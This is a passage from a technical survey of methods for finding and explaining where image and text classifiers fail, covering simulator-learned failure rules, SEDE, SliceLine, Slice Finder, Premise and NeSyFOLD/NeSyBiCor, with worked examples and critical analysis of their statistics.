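The failure rules apply to very few scenes. PRANGER is one of 14 equally likely models, so the traffic-island rule fits at most 7% of the scenes that the original program generates. With a failure rate of 87.2%, the rule can account for at most 18% of all failures there, and the distance condition lowers that share further. The low-sun rule requires, among other conditions, one kind of weather and a time before 8:00, so it fits at most 1.2% of scenes and accounts for less than 3% of failures. Kim and colleagues report that the failure rules had very low recall on the test images, in some cases zero. They also report that the best failure rules cover 69% to 96% of the "feature space", but this cannot be the share of scenes that fit the rules.

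The rule for the car cutting in is even narrower, fixing the models of three cars and restricting their colours. The models alone would match about one scene in 2,744, and the learner had only 950 images, so the rule probably describes a single training image and scenes similar to it. It still captures a real weakness of the detector in the game, because the detector failed on 57.3% of the 500 new images that fit the rule, more than five times the original rate. With a fixed data set and no new images, there would be good reason to discard the rule.

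Collecting failures takes fewer images with the refined programs. At the rates in the table, 500 failures at the traffic island would take about 570 images instead of 1,440, and 500 failures with the car cutting in would take about 870 instead of 4,800. Kim and colleagues suggest retraining the detector on such images, but the 2019 version of their paper reports no retraining. Even fixing every error in the scenes that fit the traffic-island rule would raise the share of correct images at the traffic island from 65.3% to at most 71.5%. Fremont and colleagues improved a car detector with images from Scenic more than earlier methods for generating training data had, but they were not testing learned failure rules.

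### Changing one feature at a time

New images show how often the detector fails when all of a rule's conditions hold, but not which conditions matter. An engineer could use the simulator to find out by taking the scenes that fit the traffic-island rule and replacing the PRANGER with each of the other 13 car models, while keeping the position, weather, time and colour the same. If the detector failed just as often, the car model would be irrelevant, and the right training data would be close-up cars of every kind. Kim and colleagues did not run this test.

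Random sampling rules out some false explanations. Scenic draws the weather and the time of day separately, so a link between rain and failure cannot arise from rain falling mostly in the evening images. Such coincidences are common in photographs from real roads.

Features that depend on each other geometrically remain a problem. Because the camera is fixed at x = −209.09, the condition on the car's x coordinate means that the car is less than 8.3 metres away along that axis, which is nearly the same as the distance condition. A rule about distance might apply on other roads, but a rule about the x coordinate is meaningless anywhere else.

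A simulator can also add objects that the user did not specify. Grand Theft Auto V sometimes placed pedestrians close to the camera, and the detector often took them for cars. The game supplied no data about pedestrians, so no rule could mention them. Kim and colleagues think this is why anchors did badly on the hidden-car scene, and they planned to switch to CARLA, a driving simulator that gives users full control. Others have since combined CARLA with Scenic. For example, *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares how well language models of different sizes write Scenic programs for CARLA.

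### Starting from failures on real images

Kim and colleagues learned their rules from simulated failures, but engineers usually want to explain failures on real photographs, which have no simulator settings attached. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem with SEDE. Fahmy and colleagues applied it to cameras that watch the driver, not the road. Two of their networks sort images of a head into nine poses, and a third locates 27 points on the face, such as the corners of the mouth. They trained all three on simulated faces and then fine-tuned them on a mixture of simulated and real ones.

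SEDE works in four steps.

1. Group the real images that the network got wrong. For each image, SEDE computes a heatmap of how much each unit in a layer contributed to the output. An earlier tool, HUDD, clusters images with similar heatmaps, on the assumption that they failed for the same reason.
2. Search the simulator for similar images. A genetic algorithm varies settings such as the angle of the head and the position of the lamp. It accepts an image into a cluster if the distance between its heatmap and that of the cluster's most central image is no greater than the cluster's radius. SEDE first collects varied images from the cluster, then looks for a failure near each of them, and finally looks for the most similar image that the network gets right.
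3. Learn rules that separate the failures from the successes, using a standard rule learner called PART. One rule in the paper's example predicts an error if the head is turned by more than 50.34 degrees.
4. Generate new images that fit the rules and retrain the network on them.

The last search in step 2 supplies close pairs of failures and successes, which help PART place the boundary accurately. But features that both images share don't help PART separate failures from successes, so its rules can omit them. For example, the rules may not mention head tilt if the head is tilted up in all the failures and all their near neighbours. SEDE therefore adds the range of values that each unmentioned setting takes among the failures.

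The simulator's settings limit what the rules can express. HUDD found 31 clusters, and SEDE produced rules for 26. For one of the other five, Fahmy and colleagues suspect that the errors were caused by jewellery, which their simulator cannot draw.

The search is also slow. The three searches took 80 hours with the simpler of two simulators and 400 hours with the more detailed one, which needs 100 seconds per image. These times appear to be per cluster. If so, searching the 11 clusters for one network with the more detailed simulator would take about six months on a single machine, although several machines could share the work.

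### How good SEDE's rules are

Fahmy and colleagues generated 500 new images for each cluster's rules and compared the failure rate on them with the rate on random simulated images. The averages in the table are unweighted means over the clusters.

| Network | Random simulated images | Images that fit the rules, average | Range across clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simple simulator | 13% | 50% | 20–94% |
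| Head pose, detailed simulator | 15% | 51% | 33–66% |
| Facial points | 57% | 74% | 61–98% |

An image that fits the rules is more than three times as likely to fail as a random one for head pose, but only 1.3 times as likely for facial points. The facial-point clusters were also less distinct. The images SEDE found for them were on average 25% closer to the cluster's central image than random failures were, compared with 81% for head pose with the simple simulator.

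The weak result for facial points is probably also due to unrealistic simulated faces. The fine-tuned network was right on 80% of real test images but only 43% of random simulated ones, so many of its simulated failures may have no counterpart on real faces. The head-pose networks, by contrast, were right on 85% to 87% of simulated images but only about 52% and 51% of real ones, so something in the real images causes errors that the simulator rarely reproduces.

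### Retraining, with a control

Fahmy and colleagues included a control that Collevati and colleagues left out. They retrained each network with the same number of added simulated images, which were either random, selected by HUDD from a random pool, or generated from SEDE's rules. The table gives accuracy on real test images, averaged over ten repeats.

| Network | Images added | Before | Random | HUDD | SEDE |
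|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simple simulator | 350 | 51.7% | 44.3% | 45.8% | 56.2% |
| Head pose, detailed simulator | 500 | 51.0% | 55.6% | 60.7% | 69.7% |
| Facial points | 450 | 80.1% | 77.4% | 79.9% | 86.1% |

SEDE did best on all three networks, by 6 to 10 percentage points. Retraining with random images from the simple simulator reduced accuracy on real images for both networks, so the choice of images mattered. These results are better evidence for a repair than those from the Super-CLEVR experiments.

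The gains are still likely to be overstated, because SEDE's clusters came from failures in the same test set that Fahmy and colleagues used to measure the improvement. In each repeat, they also retrained the network three times and kept the version with the best test accuracy. All three methods benefited from that choice, and HUDD also used the clusters, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute gains. For head pose, the training photographs showed one person and the 500 test photographs showed another, so the rules may have captured what was difficult about the second person's face.

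It is also unclear how much the rules themselves contributed. Step 2 already produces failures that resemble the real ones, and an engineer could retrain the network on those without learning any rules. Fahmy and colleagues do not test this. With rules, though, generating more images takes little computation once the search is over, and a safety engineer can see which situations to worry about.

### Whether simulated failures recur on real roads

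A rule that predicts a detector's failures in a simulator may describe a fault in the rendering. The direct test is to find real images that fit the rule and compare the detector's failure rate on them with its rate on other real images. Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) built a tool for this in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*. They wrote that the question of whether failures found in simulation are reproducible on the real system "has not been answered".

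Their tool takes a Scenic program and searches a collection of labelled road images for scenes the program could have generated. It translates the program into logical constraints and checks one feature at a time. For example, it checks whether the camera car is on a road, then whether its heading fits the road, then whether another car is 4 to 10 metres ahead. An image matches if its labels satisfy every constraint, even if it shows additional cars.

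In *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs*, Kim, Shanker and colleagues (2025) extended the search to recordings in which vehicles move. They translate each vehicle's behaviour into a state machine and check whether the recording is a possible run of it. One such behaviour is following a lane until an obstacle is near and then changing lanes. They report that this method is more accurate than commercial vision-language models and orders of magnitude faster. Both papers present their experiments as tests of the search, and neither lists a test of a learned failure rule among its contributions.

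Such a test might not cover the whole rule, because the 2021 tool compares only features that the program and the labels have in common. Real labels will not include a car model called PRANGER, so the traffic-island rule would shrink to "a car close by on a traffic island". A low failure rate on the matching images could then mean either that the failure exists only in the game or that it depends on the car model. The search may also return very few images, because cars seldom drive over traffic islands.

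Even if a detector failed at the same rate in the game and on the road, it could be failing for different reasons. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) compared real driving images with synthetic versions of the same scenes, measuring whether a network gave similar outputs on both and whether it relied on the same evidence in the image. Across ten image generators and three networks, similar outputs were at best a weak and inconsistent sign of similar evidence. If a detector misses nearby cars for different reasons in the two settings, training it on images from the game would do little to reduce its misses on the road.

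Rules learned in a simulator also don't cover failures that never occur there. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) describes a search for such failures that uses both a proxy system and the target system it stands in for. In a test with a robot arm, the search found scenes in which the arm grasped a can in the proxy but failed in the target. Making the simulated images more realistic before testing can narrow this gap. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) uses a network to translate the simulator's output into images resembling photographs, and searches for settings that still cause failures after the translation.

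Some failures on real images may not fit a compact rule. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) examines networks that estimate the orientation of a spacecraft, on a benchmark for the step from simulated to real images. On the two sets of real images, the errors were spread widely. Only 3% to 10% of them were near 180 degrees, fewer than the 19% expected from random guessing. Many more would be that large if the large errors came from confusing the spacecraft with a flipped copy of itself.

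Anyone with the trained networks could partly test SEDE's head-pose rules without a search tool. The real photographs come from BIWI, a public data set that gives the measured angle of the head in each picture, so the tester could select the photographs that meet a rule's angle conditions and count the errors.

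## Exhaustive search for error-prone groups in tables and text

Tables, such as those of patient records or loan applications, already describe each case by named columns. A program can use those columns as its vocabulary, without a simulator or a scene graph. It can then compare the classifier's error rate on every combination of column values, but the number of combinations makes this difficult.

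A table with ten attributes, each with five possible values, has 10 × 5 = 50 single conditions, such as "occupation = farming". Two conditions on different attributes can combine in 45 × 25 = 1,125 ways, and three in 120 × 125 = 15,000 ways. That makes 16,175 conjunctions of up to three conditions. With fifty attributes the total is 2,480,875, and allowing a fourth condition raises it to about 146 million. A search this large takes time and turns up many groups that look error-prone only by chance.

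### SliceLine's score

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, presented a search that returns the K highest-scoring slices out of all possible conjunctions, where the user chooses K. For a slice S that contains |S| of the n cases, the score is

α × (error rate in S ÷ overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (n ÷ |S| − 1).

In SliceLine's score, the term weighted by α grows with the slice's error rate, and the term weighted by (1 − α) is a penalty that grows as the slice gets smaller. The user sets α, which is at most 1. The full data set scores 0, and SliceLine returns only slices that score above 0.

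In the worked example from the first section, a classifier got 100 of 1,000 images wrong, including 30 of the 40 north-facing bicycles. That slice's error rate is 7.5 times the overall rate, and the data set is 25 times as large as the slice. With α = 0.95, the slice's score is 0.95 × 6.5 − 0.05 × 24 = 4.98. The table compares this score with those of two other slices from the same example.

| Slice | Images | Errors | α = 0.5 | α = 0.95 | α = 0.99 |
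|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 100 | 35 | −3.25 | 1.93 | 2.39 |
| Bicycle facing north | 40 | 30 | −8.75 | 4.98 | 6.20 |
| Red bicycle facing north | 12 | 12 | −36.67 | 4.43 | 8.09 |

The ranking depends on α. North-facing bicycles rank first at 0.95, and red bicycles at 0.99. By default, SliceLine would leave out the 12 red bicycles at any α, because it ignores slices smaller than 32 cases or 1% of the data, whichever is larger.

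Sagadeeva and Boehm describe size and error as balanced at α = 0.5, and their pseudocode lists 0.5 as the default. But at 0.5 no slice can score above 0, so the search would return nothing. Rearranging the formula shows why. If c is the share of all errors that fall in the slice, the score equals

(n ÷ |S|) × (αc − (1 − α)) − (2α − 1).

At α = 0.5 this is never positive, because c cannot exceed 1. At α = 0.95, the value used in most of the experiments, a slice can score above 0 only if it contains more than 5.3% of all errors. If a classifier had thirty separate weaknesses, each responsible for about 3% of its errors, SliceLine would miss all of them. Raising α to 0.99 lowers the limit to about 1%.

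### Discarding whole families of slices

Adding a condition to a slice never increases its number of cases or errors. It can still raise the error rate, so SliceLine calculates the highest score that the slice could reach with more conditions.

Suppose the example also includes 50 images of buses, 8 of them misclassified. Any slice of buses, such as "bus and facing south", contains at most 8 errors and must contain at least 32 images to count. The highest possible score comes from a slice of 32 images that includes all 8 errors, and it is 0.95 × 1.5 − 0.05 × 30.25 = −0.09. No slice of buses can score above 0, so SliceLine can discard them all without looking at the images. With ten attributes of five values, each single condition occurs in 945 longer conjunctions, so this calculation removes 945 of the 16,175 candidates.

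The limits get stricter as the search goes on. Once SliceLine has K slices, it also discards any family that cannot beat the lowest-scoring of them. A conjunction of three conditions contains three shorter ones of two conditions each, and SliceLine applies the lowest size and error limits among them. It never discards a slice that could score higher than those it returns, so the result is as good as if it had checked every slice.

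SliceLine then evaluates the remaining candidates with matrix operations. It turns the table into a matrix X, with a row for each case and a column for each attribute value. An entry is 1 if the value applies to the case and 0 otherwise. A second matrix, S, describes the candidate slices in the same way. Each entry of the product XSᵀ counts how many of a slice's conditions a case meets. For the slice "bicycle and facing north", a north-facing bicycle gets a 2 and a north-facing car gets a 1, so the entries equal to 2 mark the members of the slice. Counting the members in each column gives the size of each slice, and multiplying the membership indicators by the list of errors gives its total error.

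Nearly all entries of X are 0. Software for sparse matrices stores only the nonzero entries and can spread the work over many processors. Sagadeeva and Boehm needed only 200 to 300 lines of code.

### Running times and correlated columns

Sagadeeva and Boehm tested SliceLine on data sets of very different sizes, including these five.

| Data set | Rows | Attributes | Attribute values |
|---|---|---|---|
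| Adult | 32,561 | 14 | 162 |
| KDD98 | 95,412 | 469 | 8,378 |
| Covtype | 581,012 | 54 | 188 |
| USCensus | 2,458,285 | 68 | 378 |
| Criteo, one day | 192,215,183 | 39 | 75,573,541 |

On Adult, a dataset of census records with people's incomes, SliceLine took 5.6 seconds to search conjunctions of up to three conditions on a machine with 112 virtual cores. With no limit on the number of conditions, it took at most 68 seconds, whereas some of the ILP runs on 2,500 vehicle scenes took many minutes.

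The Criteo data are click logs from an advertising company. SliceLine searched them for slices of up to six conditions in 42 minutes on a cluster of 13 machines. Only 209 of the 75.6 million attribute values occurred in at least 1% of the rows, and SliceLine dropped the rest at the start, which made the search smaller. Because of this threshold, it could not find any slice with fewer than 1.9 million cases. The minimum size can be lowered, but doing so raised the running time more than tenfold on some of the other data sets.

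Pruning works poorly when columns are correlated. In census data, for example, nearly every husband is also listed as married, so adding "married" to "husband" removes almost nobody. The slice stays large and keeps its errors, so the limits on its score barely change. Covtype and USCensus contain groups of such columns, and Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop the search at three or four conditions. The guarantee of finding the best slices then covers only conjunctions up to that length.

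The search can grow quickly even on a small table. Sagadeeva and Boehm took a table of 397 salaries with five attributes and duplicated its rows and columns. Without pruning and the removal of duplicate candidates, the search exhausted 768 GB of memory after four conditions.

### Slice Finder's two searches

An older system, Slice Finder, takes a different approach to ranking. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, decided against a weighted score because users would find the weights hard to set. Their system prefers slices with fewer conditions, then larger slices, and stops once it has K of them. Every slice must reach a minimum effect size, which is the difference between the classifier's average loss on the slice and on all other cases, measured in standard deviations. (The loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. If every error counts as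 1, the average loss is the error rate.)

Slice Finder's lattice search goes through all conjunctions with one condition, then those with two, and so on. Once it reports a slice, it skips every narrower version of that slice. This keeps the list short but can leave out the more useful rule. In the worked example, bicycles as a whole have an effect size of 0.72. With a threshold of 0.4, which Chung and colleagues use in several experiments, Slice Finder would report "bicycle" and skip "bicycle and facing north", whose effect size is 1.9. Sagadeeva and Boehm make the same objection.

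The alternative is to train a decision tree to separate misclassified cases from correct ones and treat each branch as a slice. Branches never overlap, so if two weak groups share members, the tree can return at most one of them.

Chung and colleagues ran both searches on a random forest that predicted whether people in the Adult data earned more than $50,000. The five slices from the lattice search were married people (14,065 cases), husbands (12,463), wives (1,406) and people with one of two exact capital gains (94 and 67). Husbands and wives together are almost as numerous as married people, so three of the five slices probably describe the same weakness. The tree's first slice was also married people, but its other slices had four or more conditions, and two of them contained only 7 and 5 people.

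Slice Finder took more than 100 seconds on these data. The comparison with SliceLine's 5.6 seconds is loose, since that time was for a single worker and the two systems stop under different conditions. Sampling can also save time. When Chung and colleagues searched 1/128 of the data, about 230 people, the slices they found scored 0.88 out of 1 for agreement with those from the full data.

### False discoveries

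A test at the 5% level flags 5% of the slices that have no real weakness. Testing 16,175 slices would therefore flag about 809 by chance if none of them had a real weakness. Many slices share members, so the false alarms would cluster, but their expected number would be the same.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each slice would then have to pass a threshold of 0.0003%. The north-facing bicycles would pass easily, but a real weakness in a small group might not.

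Chung and colleagues instead use α-investing, which does not require the number of tests in advance. (Here α is a significance level, not SliceLine's weight.) The program starts with a budget for false alarms, uses part of it on each test and regains some whenever a slice passes. Slice Finder's version risks the whole budget on each test, assuming that the real weaknesses are among the large slices it tests early. A failed test may therefore leave little for later slices.

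This correction does not account for the slices that Slice Finder discards before testing, when it uses the same data to remove every slice below the effect-size threshold. A slice of 20 cases that reaches 0.4 will usually also pass a test at the 5% level, so the test adds little protection. The problem affects only small slices, because a random group of several hundred cases would almost never reach 0.4. But the slices of 5 and 7 people are small, and Chung and colleagues did not test them. For that comparison, they assumed that every slice was statistically significant.

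SliceLine does not correct for multiple testing. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that the minimum slice size, the short list of results and human inspection of that list make false discoveries unlikely. This is reasonable on large data sets. With 2.5 million census records, the smallest permitted slice has about 24,600 people, so chance hardly affects its error rate.

The argument fails on small data sets. If the 1,000 images in the worked example had ten attributes with five equally common values each, a slice with two conditions would hold about 40 images. Even if the 100 errors were distributed completely at random, about 5 of the 1,125 such slices would contain ten or more errors, enough for a positive score at α = 0.95. SliceLine returns four slices by default, so all four could be due to chance. However, most of their scores would be below 1, far lower than the north-facing bicycles' score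 of 4.98.

A held-out check would solve most of this problem. An engineer could search half of the data, keep the ten best slices and test only those on the other half. Ten tests at the 5% level produce half a false alarm on average. However, the search would cover only half as many errors. Neither Slice Finder nor SliceLine includes such a check. Kim and colleagues got the same protection in the driving experiments by generating new images for each rule.

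### Word patterns that mark errors in text

Text makes the search much larger because every word can serve as a predicate. One collection of questions about images contains 2,429 different words, which form about 2.4 billion three-word combinations. Most words are rare, so SliceLine's default minimum group size would exclude them.

*Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method called Premise for such data. Premise looks for a small set of patterns that describes the errors without repetition, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best patterns. A pattern is a combination of words, and any position can hold a group of alternatives. For example, a pattern can combine "what" with exactly one of "color", "colors" and "colour". Premise takes the alternatives from word embeddings, which represent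 words as lists of numbers so that words with related meanings are close together.

Premise chooses patterns by description length, the number of bits needed to describe the data. Imagine a receiver who knows which of 1,000 questions the classifier got wrong, and a sender who has to tell the receiver which questions contain a certain word. If the word occurs in 40 questions, picking out the right 40 takes

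log₂ C(1000, 40) ≈ 238 bits,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Now suppose that 30 of the 40 are among the 100 questions the classifier got wrong. The sender can describe the wrong and the right questions separately, which takes

log₂ C(100, 30) + log₂ C(900, 10) ≈ 85 + 76 = 161 bits.

The link between the word and the errors saves 77 bits. If the word had occurred in 4 of the wrong questions and 36 of the right ones, as expected by chance, the saving would be only about 2 bits.

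The sender must also describe the patterns, which takes about 11 bits per word with a vocabulary of 2,429 words. A pattern stays only if it saves more bits than its description takes. This roughly corrects for the size of the search, because a larger vocabulary makes every pattern's description longer.

Checking all possible sets of patterns would be impossible, so Premise starts with single words and repeatedly adds or merges whichever candidate saves the most bits. Each candidate must also pass Fisher's exact test at the 1% level, meaning that a link with the errors at least this strong would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Hedderich and colleagues do not correct this test for the number of candidates and rely on description length to remove the remaining false ones. Premise scored above 0.92 out of 1 at recovering patterns planted in artificial text, but only 0.3 to 0.4 without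 the test.

Hedderich and colleagues applied Premise to Visual7W, a model from 2016 that correctly answered 54% of multiple-choice questions about images. Premise found 29 patterns linked to wrong answers and 26 linked to right ones, whereas a decision tree produced 4,309 patterns. One of the 29 was "how" with "many", as in "how many elephants are there", so the model had trouble counting. The published tables give an example question for each pattern but not the share of matching questions that the model got wrong, so readers cannot rank the weaknesses.

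Some of the patterns for right answers reveal faults in the data. Questions about who took the photo are hard in principle, but the recorded answer is nearly always "photographer", and the model is marked right for giving it. The model is also marked right for answering "unknown word" to questions about the time on a clock, since that is usually the recorded answer because the model's vocabulary is too small.

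### A repair based on word patterns

Hedderich and colleagues also used the patterns to repair a network that marks the names of people, places and organisations in text. The network had an F1 of 0.93 on news text like its training data but only 0.61 on OntoNotes, a collection with a wider range of topics. Premise found 190 patterns in 16,000 OntoNotes sentences. The experimenters took the 50 that saved the most bits, drew five matching sentences for each from separate training data, and trained the network further on the resulting 240 sentences. (Two patterns had no matches.)

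F1 rose to 0.67, whereas further training on randomly chosen sentences raised it only to 0.62. Both figures are averages over 20 repeats, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The vehicle experiments lacked a random control of this kind. The experiment does not show whether misclassified sentences chosen without patterns would have worked equally well.

It is also unclear how much better the network became at recognising names. Several of the patterns come from differences between the two collections, such as how they write brackets or label "Wall Street". Others, such as "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel", come from Bible passages where nobody had labelled the names. Training on those passages would teach the network to ignore names it had recognised correctly, and F1 would rise because the test labels omit them too.

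On an ordinary desktop processor, Premise took up to 20 minutes on the questions about images and up to 4 hours on the OntoNotes sentences. Slice Finder did not finish any run within 12 hours. The comparison did not include SliceLine.

### Newer searches

These running times and error patterns are old. The newer of the two question-answering models in the Premise experiments dates from 2019, and Premise already found no colour or position patterns for it, though it did for Visual7W. Today's models probably fail on different questions. However, the search methods do not depend on the model, and later work has extended them.

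Engineers often change their data after finding a weak slice, and repeating the full search after every change is wasteful. Zoepffel, Dionysio and Boehm (2025), in *Incremental SliceLine for Iterative ML Model Debugging under Updates*, reuse results from earlier runs to discard slices sooner. They report that this is up to ten times as fast as a full SliceLine search.

Other work applies the search to images. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) runs SliceLine on attributes such as gender and occlusion (how much of the subject is hidden). *HiBug2* (2025) builds a tree of image slices by adding one attribute at a time, and drops slices that match too few images. *SubROC* (2025) uses a different measure of failure and looks for groups with an unusual AUC. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case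 higher than a random negative one.

A more basic change would be to stop combining size and error in a single score. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, show that such a score can rank groups wrongly in small samples. They simulated one group that truly differed from the population and a larger group that did not. With 30 cases from the group that differed, a common score that multiplies size by deviation ranked the larger group higher in more than 20% of trials. SliceLine uses a different formula, so this error rate does not apply to it.

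Yang and colleagues instead look for the group that deviates most at each minimum size. In the worked example, an engineer might see red north-facing bicycles at a minimum of 1% of the images, all north-facing bicycles at 4% and all bicycles at 10%, and could choose among them without setting α. Their method, AtomSD, trains a tree to divide the data into regions within which the outcome's distribution does not vary, then combines regions until the group is large enough. They prove that, if the data consist of such regions, the best group at any minimum size can be made of whole regions plus at most part of one more. Choosing the best regions exactly is still too hard in general, so AtomSD adds them greedily. On 19 data sets, it had the best average rank across a wide range of minimum sizes.

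Those tests used numerical outcomes such as prices, not classifier errors. An engineer could use "wrong" and "right" as the outcome, but the resulting groups might be harder to act on. For example, a group that combines north-facing bicycles with buses at night could have a high error rate but two unrelated causes, each needing its own repair.

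## Rules read from a network's own filters and used to correct bias

When photographs come without named columns or scene graphs, a rule learner can use the network's internal units as columns. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) does this for convolutional networks that classify images.

A convolutional network slides many small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly it responded at each position. Filters in the last convolutional layer often respond to whole objects, such as beds or sinks. NeSyFOLD keeps the network up to that layer and replaces everything after it with a logic program.

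### From filter activations to rules

For each training image, NeSyFOLD reduces every filter's feature map to a single number, its overall strength. It then marks the filter true if that strength exceeds a threshold of 0.6 times the filter's mean strength plus 0.7 times its standard deviation, and false otherwise. If a filter has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, the threshold is 8.8, so strengths of 9 and 30 both count as true.

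The experiments use VGG16, a network with 512 filters in its last convolutional layer, so each image becomes a row of 512 zeros and ones. FOLD-SE-M, a relative of the FOLD-R++ learner from the vehicle experiments, learns rules with exceptions from this table. A rule first looks like this:

target(X,'2') :- not 3(X), 54(X), not ab1(X).

Image X belongs to class 2 if filter 54 is active, filter 3 is inactive and the exception ab1, which another rule defines, does not apply. After naming, the same rule becomes:

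target(X,'bathroom') :- not bed(X), bathtub(X), not ab1(X).

The program tries the rules from the top and uses the first one that holds, so a rule low in the list applies only to images that match none of the rules above it.

### How a filter gets its name

To name a filter, NeSyFOLD takes the ten images that activate it most strongly and marks the region of each where the filter responded. It scores objects by comparing these regions with segmentation masks, in which people have labelled every pixel with its object. It then names the filter after the top-scoring object and any others whose scores are within a set margin of the top score. With scores of 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers, a margin of 0.1 gives the name "cabinets1_door1". The digits distinguish filters that share a concept.

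Padalkar and colleagues call the score "intersection over union", but their formula divides the overlap by the size of the filter's region alone. This favours large backgrounds. Suppose the region covers 100 pixels, 60 of them wall and 40 of them sink, in an image with 2,000 pixels of wall and 50 of sink. The published formula gives 0.6 for the wall and 0.4 for the sink, so the filter is labelled "wall". True intersection over union would give 0.03 for the wall and 0.36 for the sink.

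The predicate's name is also based on only ten images, though the predicate may be true of thousands. If the ten images that activate a filter most strongly all show bathtubs, the filter may still pass its threshold on any large white surface.

The experimenters checked the names on test images that the rules had classified correctly, judging whether the region behind each active filter showed at least one of the concepts in its name. Wider margins put more concepts into each name and so raised the score. The check excluded images that the rules misclassified, so it left out the cases where a filter causes an error by, for example, mistaking a white sink for a bathtub.

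### Accuracy and fidelity with more classes

The tests used photographs of rooms and roads from the Places collection, and a set of German traffic signs. The table shows results for networks trained with Elite BackProp, a method that associates each class with a few filters. Fidelity is again the rules' agreement with the network, and size is the total number of conditions across the rules.

| Images | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Size |
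|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97% | 92% | 93% | 12 |
| 3 kinds of room | 94% | 86% | 87% | 16 |
| 5 kinds of room | 85% | 67% | 70% | 30 |
| 10 kinds of room | 70% | 44% | 49% | 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 85% | 85% | 99 |

Across all seven data sets, NeSyFOLD's rules averaged 78% accuracy with 36 conditions when Elite BackProp was used, and 75% with 120 conditions when it was not. ERIC, an earlier system of the same kind, averaged 72% with 211 conditions.

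The rules did much better on 43 traffic signs than on ten kinds of room, so the number of classes is not the only thing that matters. Padalkar and colleagues think signs are easier for filters to learn because they have clearer edges. However, the result for signs was unstable, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points over five runs. For the rooms, they learned the rules from only the 10% of training images in each class with the highest confidence scores. This leaves out most of the difficult images, which an engineer looking for errors would want.

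The rules are also a poor guide to the network's mistakes. With two kinds of room, the network gets about 3 images in 100 wrong and the rules get 8 wrong. The two agree on 93, so they must share about 2 errors, and about 6 of the rules' 8 errors are ones the network doesn't make. By the same arithmetic, the rules for ten kinds of room reproduce between 5 and 18 of the network's 30 errors per 100 images. The rules' mistakes come mostly from the conversion to zeros and ones.

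### Pushing filters away from unwanted concepts

Readable rules can reveal a network's bias. In a well-known example of such bias, a network labels huskies as wolves because the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Bias Correction in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues, 2024) presents NeSyBiCor, a method designed to remove such biases.

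A person first reads the rules and marks concepts as desired or undesired for each class. For "desert road", ground, sand and desert were desired, while sky and building were undesired. For "bathroom", sink and toilet were desired, while wall and floor were undesired.

NeSyBiCor then turns each concept into a list of numbers. For "sky", it finds the filters that have "sky" in their names and count in favour of "desert road". It averages each filter's feature maps over the filter's ten strongest images, and then averages the results over the filters. Retraining minimises

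L_CE + Σ_i Σ_j [ λ_B Σ_b cos(r_ij, r_b) − λ_G Σ_g cos(r_ij, r_g) ].

L_CE is the ordinary penalty for wrong labels, and r_ij is the feature map of filter j on image i, written out as a list. The lists r_b and r_g represent an undesired concept b and a desired concept g. The cosine (cos) measures how similar two lists are and equals 1 when they are proportional. A filter therefore increases the penalty when its map resembles the list for an undesired concept, and reduces it when its map resembles the list for a desired one.

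The experimenters set λ_B, the weight on similarity to undesired concepts, to 0.05 and λ_G, the weight for desired concepts, to 0.001. If a filter's map has a similarity of 0.8 to both "sky" (undesired) and "ground" (desired), "sky" adds 0.04 to the penalty and "ground" subtracts only 0.0008, so the method mostly suppresses undesired concepts. Retraining lasts 50 passes through the data. Every five passes, NeSyBiCor extracts new rules and updates the concept lists, in case a filter has learned to detect another kind of sky.

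The loss is flawed because it represents concepts with feature maps, which have one number for each position in the image and so record where a filter responded but not what it responded to. The list for "sky" is roughly a pattern of high values near the top of the picture. A filter for treetops or roofs would produce a similar pattern and incur a similar penalty. The published formula also does not depend on the class of the image, even though "tree" is desired for forest roads and undesired for streets and highways.

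This problem is worse when a filter's name contains several concepts. In the first rule set for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, four filters count in favour of "bathroom": sink1_toilet1_wall4, wall10, sink2_wall5 and wall7_sink3. All four contribute to the undesired concept "wall", and three of them also contribute to the desired concept "sink". The loss therefore pushes filters away from nearly the same pattern it pulls them towards, and the push has 50 times the weight of the pull.

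### What the retraining changed

The experimenters tested NeSyBiCor on six sets of two or three scenes from Places, with 4,000 training and 1,000 test images per scene. The last column of the table shows the share of classified training images where the decision involved an undesired concept.

| Scenes | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Size | Undesired concept used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 86% → 78% | 87% → 74% | 41 → 11 | 66% → 47% |
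| Desert road, forest road, street | 91% → 93% | 93% → 86% | 23 → 9 | 36% → 1% |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 79% → 74% | 82% → 78% | 51 → 24 | 67% → 29% |
| Bathroom, bedroom | 92% → 93% | 92% → 88% | 23 → 6 | 11% → 0% |
| Desert road, street | 97% → 97% | 97% → 96% | 10 → 4 | 46% → 0% |
| Desert road, highway | 86% → 86% | 91% → 77% | 27 → 6 | 46% → 36% |

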